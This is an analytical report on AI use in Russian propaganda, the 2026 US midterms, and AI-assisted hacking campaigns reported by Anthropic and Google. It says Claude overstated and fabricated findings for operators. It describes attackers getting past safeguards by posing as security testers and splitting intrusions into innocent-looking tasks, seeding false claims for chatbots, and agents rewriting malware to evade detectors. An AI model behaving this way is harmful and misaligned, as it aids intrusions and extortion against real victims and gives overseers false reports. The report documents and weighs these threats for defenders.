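The best clue that a propagandist used a language model is a note the model wrote for its user, left in the published article by mistake. This can happen when the model's output is published automatically. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such notes on DC Weekly, a fake American news site that served a Russian influence operation. One note said that the article favoured Republicans and showed Democrats in a negative light. Another article carried a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News, whose story the model had apparently rewritten.

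Only a few articles contained these notes, so the notes alone can't show that a model wrote the rest. But the first leaked note dates from 20 September 2023, and other articles changed that day too. The researchers could trace every earlier story to another website that had published it in almost the same words. From 20 September the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story published elsewhere on the same day. Output also rose. A team of human rewriters could explain the new wording and the extra articles, but not the notes.

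Writing style is weaker evidence. Some phrases and punctuation are common in AI text, but people use them too, and some of the operators OpenAI banned had removed long dashes to avoid suspicion. Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the articles it flags if AI text is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of a site's articles are AI-written, about 95% of the flags will be right, but if only 2% are, about 27% will be.

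DC Weekly published less in the two months before it adopted AI, so comparing its later output with those months would have exaggerated the increase. Wack and colleagues instead compared the AI period with the busier months before the slowdown.

Pictures and video are no easier for a chatbot to judge. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. Investigators therefore often call a video only "likely" AI-generated. Like the AI companies, they catch careless operators most easily.

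### One Russian site before and after AI

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed DC Weekly, a website with invented journalists and a professional-looking design. Most of its articles probably served to disguise a few made-up stories, such as the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated the yacht story.

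Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. For the topic scores in this table, a separate model rated how well each article fitted a description, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then compared June with October.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier months before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
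| Mix of topics within an article (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The increase in output is large, and AI is the most likely explanation, though the operators may have changed other things in the same month. Besides rewriting text, the model scored possible source articles for importance, and the operators presumably used the scores to choose among them. An experiment that tests only a model's writing would not measure the time this saves.

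AI also let the site copy from more sources. It had relied mainly on the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, whose articles already had a suitable slant. With a model, the operators could add that slant to mainstream articles or translate Russian state media into English.

The evidence that the site covered a wider range of topics is less clear than the table suggests. Wack and colleagues used entropy, which is zero when an article belongs entirely to one topic and rises as it spreads across several. They averaged the entropy of individual articles, which measures how mixed the articles were, not how many topics the site covered. The topic scores show a real shift, but Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, less than three weeks after the change, which may explain part of it. Guns and crime still came up more often when the researchers controlled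 for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers accept that this could be an accidental result of using AI rather than a deliberate choice.

To test persuasion, the researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults. They drew ten articles at random from each period and asked readers whether they agreed with the main point. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above the level among people who had not read them. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1.

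This fits the laboratory result that GPT-3 could write propaganda almost as persuasive as the original. The older articles had come from established partisan outlets, so the model was roughly matching professional writers of slanted news. But 20 articles on one subject can't rule out a modest difference in either direction. The study also measured only how much the site published and how paid survey participants reacted, so it doesn't show whether the extra articles attracted more readers.

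### Changing the conversation

The yacht story was part of a longer campaign that Microsoft named Storm-1516. Its operators use "narrative laundering", in which they invent a story, put it online and pay social media influencers to repeat it to audiences likely to believe it. Ordinary people eventually share it without knowing where it came from.

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) measured how 11 of these stories affected discussion on X between July 2023 and December 2024. All 11 claimed that Zelenskyy or his wife had bought something extravagant. The stories contained words that people rarely used when discussing Zelenskyy, such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier", so the researchers could count posts that contained both his name and the story's unusual word.

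Before a story appeared, its keywords turned up in less than 0.1% of posts about the couple. The average rose to 7.5% in the week after the story appeared, then fell to 1% the week after that. The keywords' share of Google searches about Zelenskyy rose from nothing to over 5%. The 7.5% included posts that disputed a story, so Warren and colleagues had a language model separate accusations of corruption from fact-checks in a sample of 40,000 posts. Accusations rose from 10% of posts to about 17%. The model found only 58% of the accusations that human readers identified, but 87% of the posts it labelled as accusations were labelled correctly.

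Earlier research looked for changes in votes or political attitudes after exposure to foreign propaganda and found none. Warren and colleagues reply that a campaign may not need to change anyone's mind. If a story fills social media, politicians may believe their supporters care about it. In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate such a share of the conversation.

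That is a plausible route to influence, but the study measures only its first stage. It doesn't show that the Bugatti story changed any politician's vote on aid to Ukraine, and it doesn't measure AI's contribution. The KGB laundered stories in much the same way during the Cold War, and paid influencers did most of the spreading in this case.

### The 2026 midterms

US intelligence agencies concluded before the 3 November 2026 midterms that the Kremlin had authorised another online influence campaign. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times, also reports that officials considered it less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier campaigns. Russia has run such operations in every federal election cycle since 2016.

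In early September, a project that tracks Russian bots warned of AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to tell Americans not to vote for Democrats. The project attributed the videos to a network called Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload, which puts the logos of real news organisations on its videos. Later that month, the same network spread false or unsupported claims about Democratic candidates in several close Senate races.

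The audience figures for such videos are unreliable. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), Bloomberg found that the bots' posts could reach 200,000 views within an hour, after which the count stopped rising. Almost nobody liked or reposted them. Real viewers do not all stop watching at once, so most of these views were probably fake.

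In October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes described a new classified report on foreign meddling. They said Russia was using AI tools to undermine trust in candidates and the elections, and opposed politicians of either party who supported Ukraine. The agencies had found no proof of attempts to hack voting systems or campaigns. Both men are Democrats, whose party was the main target, and the public can't read the report. But outside researchers had already identified much of the same activity from public posts.

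### A false video that AI tools repeated

The best-known case involved James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, a new account on X posted two videos in which a supposed former pupil falsely accused Talarico of sexual abuse. The real person whose name was used told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that the man shown was someone else.

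Graphika judged that the operators had probably made the videos with AI. Linvill said that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that fifteen accounts Linvill identified as bots shared the claim immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, which had about 857,000 views within a day. X then suspended the original account and one of the large ones. The researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516 partly because those large accounts had promoted its stories before.

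Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. The AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention it.

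An accusation in a chatbot's answer can look more credible than the same accusation from an unknown account. Google and Microsoft had both announced midterm safeguards in September. The test covered only one claim on one day, and it can't show how many voters asked that question or believed the answer.

### Filling the web with false articles

Some propagandists may publish a false claim on many websites so that language models will pick it up, a tactic called grooming or seeding. AI companies collect web pages to train their models, so a claim that appears often enough may influence what a model learns. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and can repeat a claim from a page published that morning.

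The Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets, is the most common suspect. For example, 11 of its sites promoted a claim that 450 Ukrainians died every month trying to cross one river to avoid military service. Ukrainian officials said 70 people had died in about four years while illegally crossing all of the country's borders, according to Decode39.

NewsGuard has run several tests of how often chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods, the latest of them with the broadcaster NPR.

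| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2024 | 57 prompts to each of 10 chatbots about 19 false claims | About a third of replies repeated a falsehood |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Claims spread by the Pravda network, put to 10 chatbots | 33% repeated a falsehood |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 30 questions to each of six chatbots about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims | About a quarter failed to debunk the claim clearly |

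*A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) presents the second result as evidence that the Pravda network had "infected" the chatbots. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that, in one case, four of the 10 chatbots cited Pravda sites and said that soldiers from Ukraine's Azov unit had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. Storm-1516 also produced the video of the burning.

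The three results don't show whether chatbots are improving, because the questions changed. In 2024, a third of the NewsGuard prompts were open attempts to generate disinformation. The 2026 test had none. Half of its questions were neutral, and the other half assumed the false claim was true. The 2026 test also counted partly correct answers as failures.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a muddled answer from Meta AI. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, the chatbot repeated the claim and attributed it to a magazine that had never reported it. It didn't warn until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Google objected that many "failed" answers, including those from its own products, offered useful context and links, and that such questions were rare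 in normal use. The first objection has some merit, although many people won't read as far as a sixth paragraph.

The 2026 test also included ordinary search engines, which earlier audits did not. Complete failures were less common among chatbots than among search engines. A search engine failed completely when the only relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims they addressed, while Microsoft's Bing summaries failed to debunk most of theirs. For someone checking a rumour, a chatbot with web access was therefore often a better choice than a page of links, even though it sometimes repeated propaganda.

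### Manipulation or a lack of good sources?

Researchers disagree about how much deliberate seeding contributes to these errors. NewsGuard argues that the Pravda network distorts models by "flooding search results and web crawlers" (quoted in infoDOCKET, 2025). The other explanation is a "data void", a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. A chatbot that searches for a day-old rumour may find only material from the people spreading it, whether or not they meant to influence chatbots.

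The Talarico case fits the data void explanation well. The claim was new, few news organisations had checked it, and the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots only incidentally. The Brennan Center's tests also support this explanation, because chatbots consistently rejected older election falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, which fact-checkers have covered for years. A working paper by Wack, described by NPR, also found that AI tools made more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

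Citations to Pravda sites are better evidence that seeding works, but they don't settle the question. In the 2026 test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in failed answers than in successful ones. Those sources may have misled it, or it may have cited them because it could find nothing better, in which case the lack of good sources would have made failure more likely anyway. To test which explanation is right, researchers could ask the same questions with the suspect sites removed from the search results, then repeat them after fact-checks appear.

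Both explanations can be true of the same answer, since a propagandist can fill a void on purpose, but they suggest different remedies. Companies can block known propaganda sites if seeding is the main problem. If the main problem is voids, blocking those sites won't supply a correct answer, and the chatbot should tell users that it has found little reliable information. Publishing fact-checks quickly should help in both cases. Wack and other researchers found that models may do much better on such questions once fact-checks enter their training data.

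### What the official counts cover

Most available counts do not measure what share of foreign influence operations use AI. Viginum, the French government's unit for detecting foreign digital interference, analysed how the operators of the Storm-1516 campaign first published 77 stories and who then amplified them. It found that the operators relied mainly on paid influencers rather than large networks of fake accounts. Because the stories come from a single campaign and include any made without AI, the count does not show how common AI use is.

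The US intelligence findings on the midterms include no public count, and Himes and Warner described the tools and targets in general terms. The government has also reduced its capacity to investigate. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that cooperation with the states and industry had weakened before the midterms. The number of official reports could therefore fall even if the number of operations did not.

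Private counts have similar limits. By 26 October, NewsGuard had recorded 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms on 12 platforms, but EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) points out that NewsGuard's tracker does not identify every claim as AI-generated. Any future count will also need a rule for borderline cases. A human-written story that a model translated and a video that AI generated entirely both "use AI", but the story might have looked much the same without it.

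### How much did AI matter?

Studies of the 2024 elections found that simple edits and existing demand for false claims mattered more than AI. A propagandist can put a false caption on an old photograph without a language model, and the people who share it often already want it to be true. Commentators had expected that year's US presidential election to be the "first AI election", with deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud flooding voters' feeds, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026).

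Much of the later evidence supports the sceptics. DC Weekly's copied articles were as persuasive as its AI-written ones. Storm-1516 pays influencers to reach audiences that already dislike its targets. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Linvill told NPR, although he thinks propaganda can reinforce what people already believe.

The rumours after the midterms also needed little fabrication. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, an assessment published three weeks after the election, describes thousands of accounts that took real power cuts and machine errors at polling places as signs of a plot against Republican voters. The rumours faded considerably after Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. He later cast doubt on the voting machines, but Open Measures saw no wider revival online and no disruptive protests. Trump's words seem to have mattered more in this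 case than the technology for producing rumours.

Democrats did better than the polls had predicted and won both chambers of Congress. The Russian campaign against them therefore probably did not have a large effect, although they might have done slightly better without it.

AI appears much more in campaigns than it did in 2024. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million by October 2026, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency with an interest in making American elections look chaotic, but the count is Wesleyan's. The project considers its total "almost certainly" too low because AI is hard to detect. The figures show that campaigns now use AI routinely, but they cover American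 political advertising rather than covert foreign propaganda, and an AI-generated advertisement need not be false.

Voters also encounter AI when they look for information, often without choosing to. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In another survey, by a foundation of political consultants, about 40% of respondents had received election details through an AI search summary. The two surveys asked different questions, but if the gap is roughly right, the summaries that did worst in the NPR test reach far more voters than the chatbots that did best.

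AI can misinform voters even when no propagandist is involved. A Princeton researcher found that AI answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92–95% of the time, and less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. An answer with the wrong deadline could keep someone from voting.

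## Cyber operations found in AI companies' accounts

AI companies can often see more of a cyberattack than of a propaganda campaign. If an attacker uses an agent to carry out the intrusion, the agent's commands and their results pass through the model, so investigators can follow events inside the victim's network. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were still copying text out of a chatbot to make malware and phishing messages (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). Within months, a criminal was using an agent to break into networks and set ransoms. In November 2026, Google described an attack that it believes AI ran from start to finish. These are extreme cases. In a large study of accounts banned by Anthropic, most were used to prepare attacks, and few were used to move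 around inside a victim's network.

### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data and extort the victims. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data Claude had copied, rather than locking the victims' files as a ransomware gang would.

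Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, assisted during live intrusions, collected passwords and disguised malicious programs as ordinary software. It then used stolen financial records to calculate ransom demands and wrote ransom notes that quoted each victim's financial figures. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher. Claude also gave the criminal alternatives, such as selling the data or blackmailing individuals named in it.

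The criminal's standing instructions set out preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Following these, Claude worked out how to get into a network and which data to take. Anthropic calls this "vibe hacking", but still considers that a person directed the campaign, because the criminal kept giving orders while leaving many details to the model.

The stolen material included patient records, social security numbers and restricted defence documents. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid a ransom. The instructions and ransom notes in its report are simulations, so readers don't get a working method, but outsiders also have little evidence to check.

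In other cases in the same report, users had less need to deceive Claude. North Korean operatives used it to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, to earn money for the country's weapons programmes. Most of their activity was work the jobs required, with 61% spent on building web interfaces and 26% on general programming. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to do basic technical work or write professional messages without Claude. The report also covers a seller of AI-written ransomware and a Chinese attacker who used Claude at nearly every stage of an intrusion.

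### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them, though some news coverage mistakenly reported 30 breaches.

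The group had built software that divided an attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real cybersecurity firms and described the work as defensive testing. This pretext worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

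Claude explored the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations: attacking a system after exploring it, using stolen passwords to go deeper, and choosing what data to take out and keep. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours searching and copying a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on the results.

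Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. But Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### Did Anthropic overstate the autonomy?

The report drew immediate criticism, partly because outsiders could verify little of it. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help defenders recognise an attack. He added that the techniques were standard and that existing products could detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but noted that readers couldn't tell which tasks AI had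 sped up or how often people had stepped in.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Meta, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, and Meta had released open-weight models, so both companies had an interest in the argument.

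Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Private sharing helps those partners protect themselves, but it doesn't let independent researchers check the published account, so Beaumont's complaint about evidence still holds.

Klein conceded much of the critics' case about autonomy. Klein described the campaign as "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and said people had done the hardest part, which was building the software that coordinated Claude. Klein estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

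The 80–90% figure therefore covers running the attacks but not preparing them. Suppose that building the software took three times as much work as running one campaign, and that AI did 85% of the running. AI's share of all the work would be about 21%. If the group used the same software for ten similar campaigns, the share would rise to about 65%. The critics are right that the headline figure overstates the model's contribution, but their objection gets weaker each time attackers reuse the software or download someone else's.

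SC Media also noted that the autonomy figure is hard to reconcile with the fabricated results, since a model can do a large share of the work and achieve nothing, for example by spending an hour on passwords that don't work. SC Media quoted a rate of "thousands of requests per second", while Anthropic's full report gives thousands of requests at a rate of several operations per second.

Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, considers much of the account plausible but probably overstated. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, he finds several details convincing, including the divided tasks, the need to correct Claude's errors and the small number of successful break-ins. The errors and the few successes make the attack look less impressive, so a company trying only to exaggerate would have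 little reason to include them.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, questioned the attackers' motives. Chinese state hackers have their own models, so Saade thought it odd that they would use an American one whose maker was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Anthropic linked the attackers to the Chinese state partly because their infrastructure overlapped with that of earlier groups, and because they worked office hours, took weekends off and paused during a Chinese holiday. It also had evidence that it didn't disclose. Later cases make Saade's theory less necessary. Russian- and Chinese-speaking attackers also used Claude after this operation was exposed, so many attackers may accept the risk of detection to use a better model.

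Later evidence has made the basic claim more credible. The UK AI Security Institute has seen models complete long simulated intrusions, and Anthropic has found the same methods in other accounts. But the percentage is still one company's estimate of activity that only it could see.

### Two espionage operations from 2026

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that it links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators were mainly interested in Ukraine and military drones. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* states that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that may have appeared only in the group's planning or scanning.

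In the confirmed thefts, the operators copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. They then spent several days working out the system's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. They took email records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a North African government technology authority. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests' devices.

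The operators used Claude to research targets, build phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Their agents also monitored whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer recognised it. People made each targeting decision, but otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instruction files.

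Anthropic argues that this reverses an old advantage for defenders. Attackers used to lose time after each new detection because they had to rewrite their tools by hand, but now agents can do the rewriting. Anthropic hedges the claim with "at least in theory", and it applies most clearly to products that recognise known malicious files. Defenders can also detect suspicious behaviour, such as someone exporting an entire mailbox, without recognising the program used.

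A group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, Hunan, ran the other operation. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and one of the two was interviewing for an offensive security job. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It took student data from an education technology company, showed that it could change a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

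Much of the group's effort went into finding new software flaws. Claude examined the software inside network devices, proposed weaknesses, wrote code to test them against copies in the group's lab, and tried again when the code failed. One process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Some may not be real, since Claude had often overstated its findings in 2025, but the group did confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product in its lab.

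Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule, collecting public material that included American military and government web pages, and a separate process summarised it in the style of intelligence reports. This work continued while the operators were away. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the collection matched state intelligence priorities, but it doesn't name a government body behind the group. It also reports that the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China, without explaining how this is consistent with the theft from the Southeast Asian agency. That theft may have been largely automated.

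### Criminals and a lone hacktivist

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates, each with its own software. One French-speaking operator automatically searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. Affiliates then used Claude to help exploit unfamiliar systems. They gave it a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it explore, write programs and try again. Anthropic notes that the operators often may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

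An affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. In about 34 hours, the same affiliate copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens covering over 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another intrusion, a single stolen token led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology provider and posted it on a public website to force the provider to pay.

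The evidence for some of the most alarming details is weaker. At an energy company, the operators claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic presents this only as their claim. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but they may not have copied all of them.

The French-speaking hacktivist acted alone and for political reasons, targeting European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them in spring 2026. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets. Claude helped develop and debug an attack that exploited a previously undocumented flaw and worked against at least four websites. Claude also coordinated agents that examined targets and reviewed code, and the hacktivist used different AI models to check the findings.

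The hacktivist stole an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including information on party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. A breach of a campaign management platform yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then combined stolen data with earlier leaks in a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people connected to the targeted movement.

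The same report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who moved from targeting hotel booking and financial technology companies to targeting the AI industry. After stealing an AI vendor's access keys, the criminal used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased version of Claude, but every attempt to reach it failed. The criminal's more conventional attacks were probably more lucrative, since the criminal had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes stolen from one earlier victim.

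Anthropic believes campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. The speed and number of intrusions make that plausible, but the investigators didn't measure it.

### Autonomy and severity

Anthropic grades the autonomy of an operation by how much people leave to the model. At the lowest level, an attacker asks the model for help with code in a conversation. In the middle, the model runs commands against a victim but a person makes each targeting decision, as in most of the Russian espionage operation. At the highest level, agents explore, break in and steal from several victims for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic puts the ShinyHunters affiliates, the hacktivist and the attacker who targeted the AI companies at this level.

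| Operation | What the model did | What people kept for themselves | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Assisted live intrusions, selected data and set ransom sums | Goals and preferred methods | At least 17 organisations possibly affected |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | An estimated 80–90% of tactical work | Targets and approval of each escalation | A handful of about 30 targets entered |
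| Russian espionage, 2026 | Ran commands, rebuilt malware, renewed stolen access on a schedule | Each targeting decision | Email records from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 identity records |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Explored and robbed several victims with little supervision | General goals and extortion | Data from about 200 customers of one provider |
| Changsha group | Searched for flaws and collected documents unattended | Research aims and hands-on intrusions | About 50 organisations targeted, at least three entered |
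| Lone hacktivist | Coordinated agents that examined and attacked targets | Targets and use of the data | At least 14 of 42 targets entered |

One operation can use several levels at once, which an overall percentage doesn't show. The Russian operators chose their targets by hand, but scheduled jobs renewed their stolen access and copied victims' cloud storage with no operator present.

The severity of an attack depends largely on what the victim holds and what the attacker does with it. A person who directs every step of an intrusion into a defence ministry can do more damage than an AI agent that steals from a hundred small shops on its own. Anthropic reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

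Autonomy mainly changes how many attacks are worth attempting. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of producing a $50,000 ransom, for an average return of $2,500. If the labour costs $5,000, the attacker loses money on average. If agents reduce that cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $2,000. Small organisations that were once unprofitable to attack become worthwhile targets, and total harm can rise even if each attack is no worse.

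A fast agent can sometimes also turn a minor break-in into a major one, because an intruder who takes full control of a cloud system in three hours may finish before anyone responds to an alarm.

### What Google has seen

Google's assessments have changed a good deal in a year. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI just to save time and were deploying malware that uses AI while it runs. Joyce's *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* described the same activity more cautiously, as experimentation. In February 2026, the group still emphasised productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reported that the group hadn't seen state hackers or propagandists achieve capabilities that fundamentally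 changed the threat.

By May, the emphasis had shifted to finding software flaws. Google described groups linked to China and North Korea that gave models specialised security data to help find them. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* describes the change as a move from experiments to mature, working methods.

In *From Prompting to Autonomy*, published in September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group gave an update on how state-linked groups use Gemini and other models. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes several of them:

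- Basin Castle, linked to China, asked models to profile valuable targets, translate deceptive messages, write malware and fix commands that failed inside a victim's network.
- Ravine Castle, also linked to China, used Gemini at every stage of its attacks. It also generated political propaganda and researched how to leak data anonymously to journalists and influencers.
- Calanque Ion, an Iranian group better known as APT42, looked for targets' email addresses, researched them and translated the pretexts it would use to approach them.
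- Midnight Neptune, a North Korean group, used AI throughout its operations to steal cryptocurrency.

Most of this is assistance, similar to the translation and office work that propagandists asked for. But another Chinese group was experimenting with a system to automate break-ins and the work that follows them. A criminal group called TeamPCP used a coding chatbot, a prompt and agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. Google disables the accounts and projects it links to such attacks.

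In its next tracker, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said that agent-run attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". Russian-speaking hackers had built a system that compares widely used software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, writes an attack and launches it against computers that have not yet installed the update. Google believes this is the first cyberattack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

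Whether it was the first depends on the definition. Anthropic had already described how the attacker of the AI companies used agents to test and exploit live web applications without supervision, but a person supplied the targets. In Google's case, working out the flaw was also automated. People still built the system and gave it access to AI models, and nothing in Otto's account suggests that the system decided on its own to attack anyone.

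The case also documents the hackers' method better than the harm they did. Data on their server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, but Otto does not report how many of these the system entered or what it stole. The attacks left conspicuous traces because the hackers had chosen speed over stealth. Google concluded from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but it did not name a group or a state. The system combined leading models with others running on the hackers' own machines, so no single AI company could have seen all of its activity.

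Google also counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The count doesn't show which of these flaws AI found. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two serious flaws on 21 October, people published hundreds of supposed attacks on them within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them.

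### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Case studies can't show which uses are common. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer by analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account did and matched this to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that divides attacks into 14 broad aims, called tactics, and hundreds of specific techniques. This produced 13,873 observations. An account could appear in several categories, so the shares of accounts in each category add up to more than 100%.

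| Task | Share of accounts that used Claude for it |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware or other tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a system's defences | 54.9% |
| Gaining higher privileges or causing damage | 22.5% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these accounts used Claude to make tools and hide them. Only 54 used it to move through a victim's network, a central part of the most dramatic cases. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, so using an agent didn't by itself indicate an advanced attacker.

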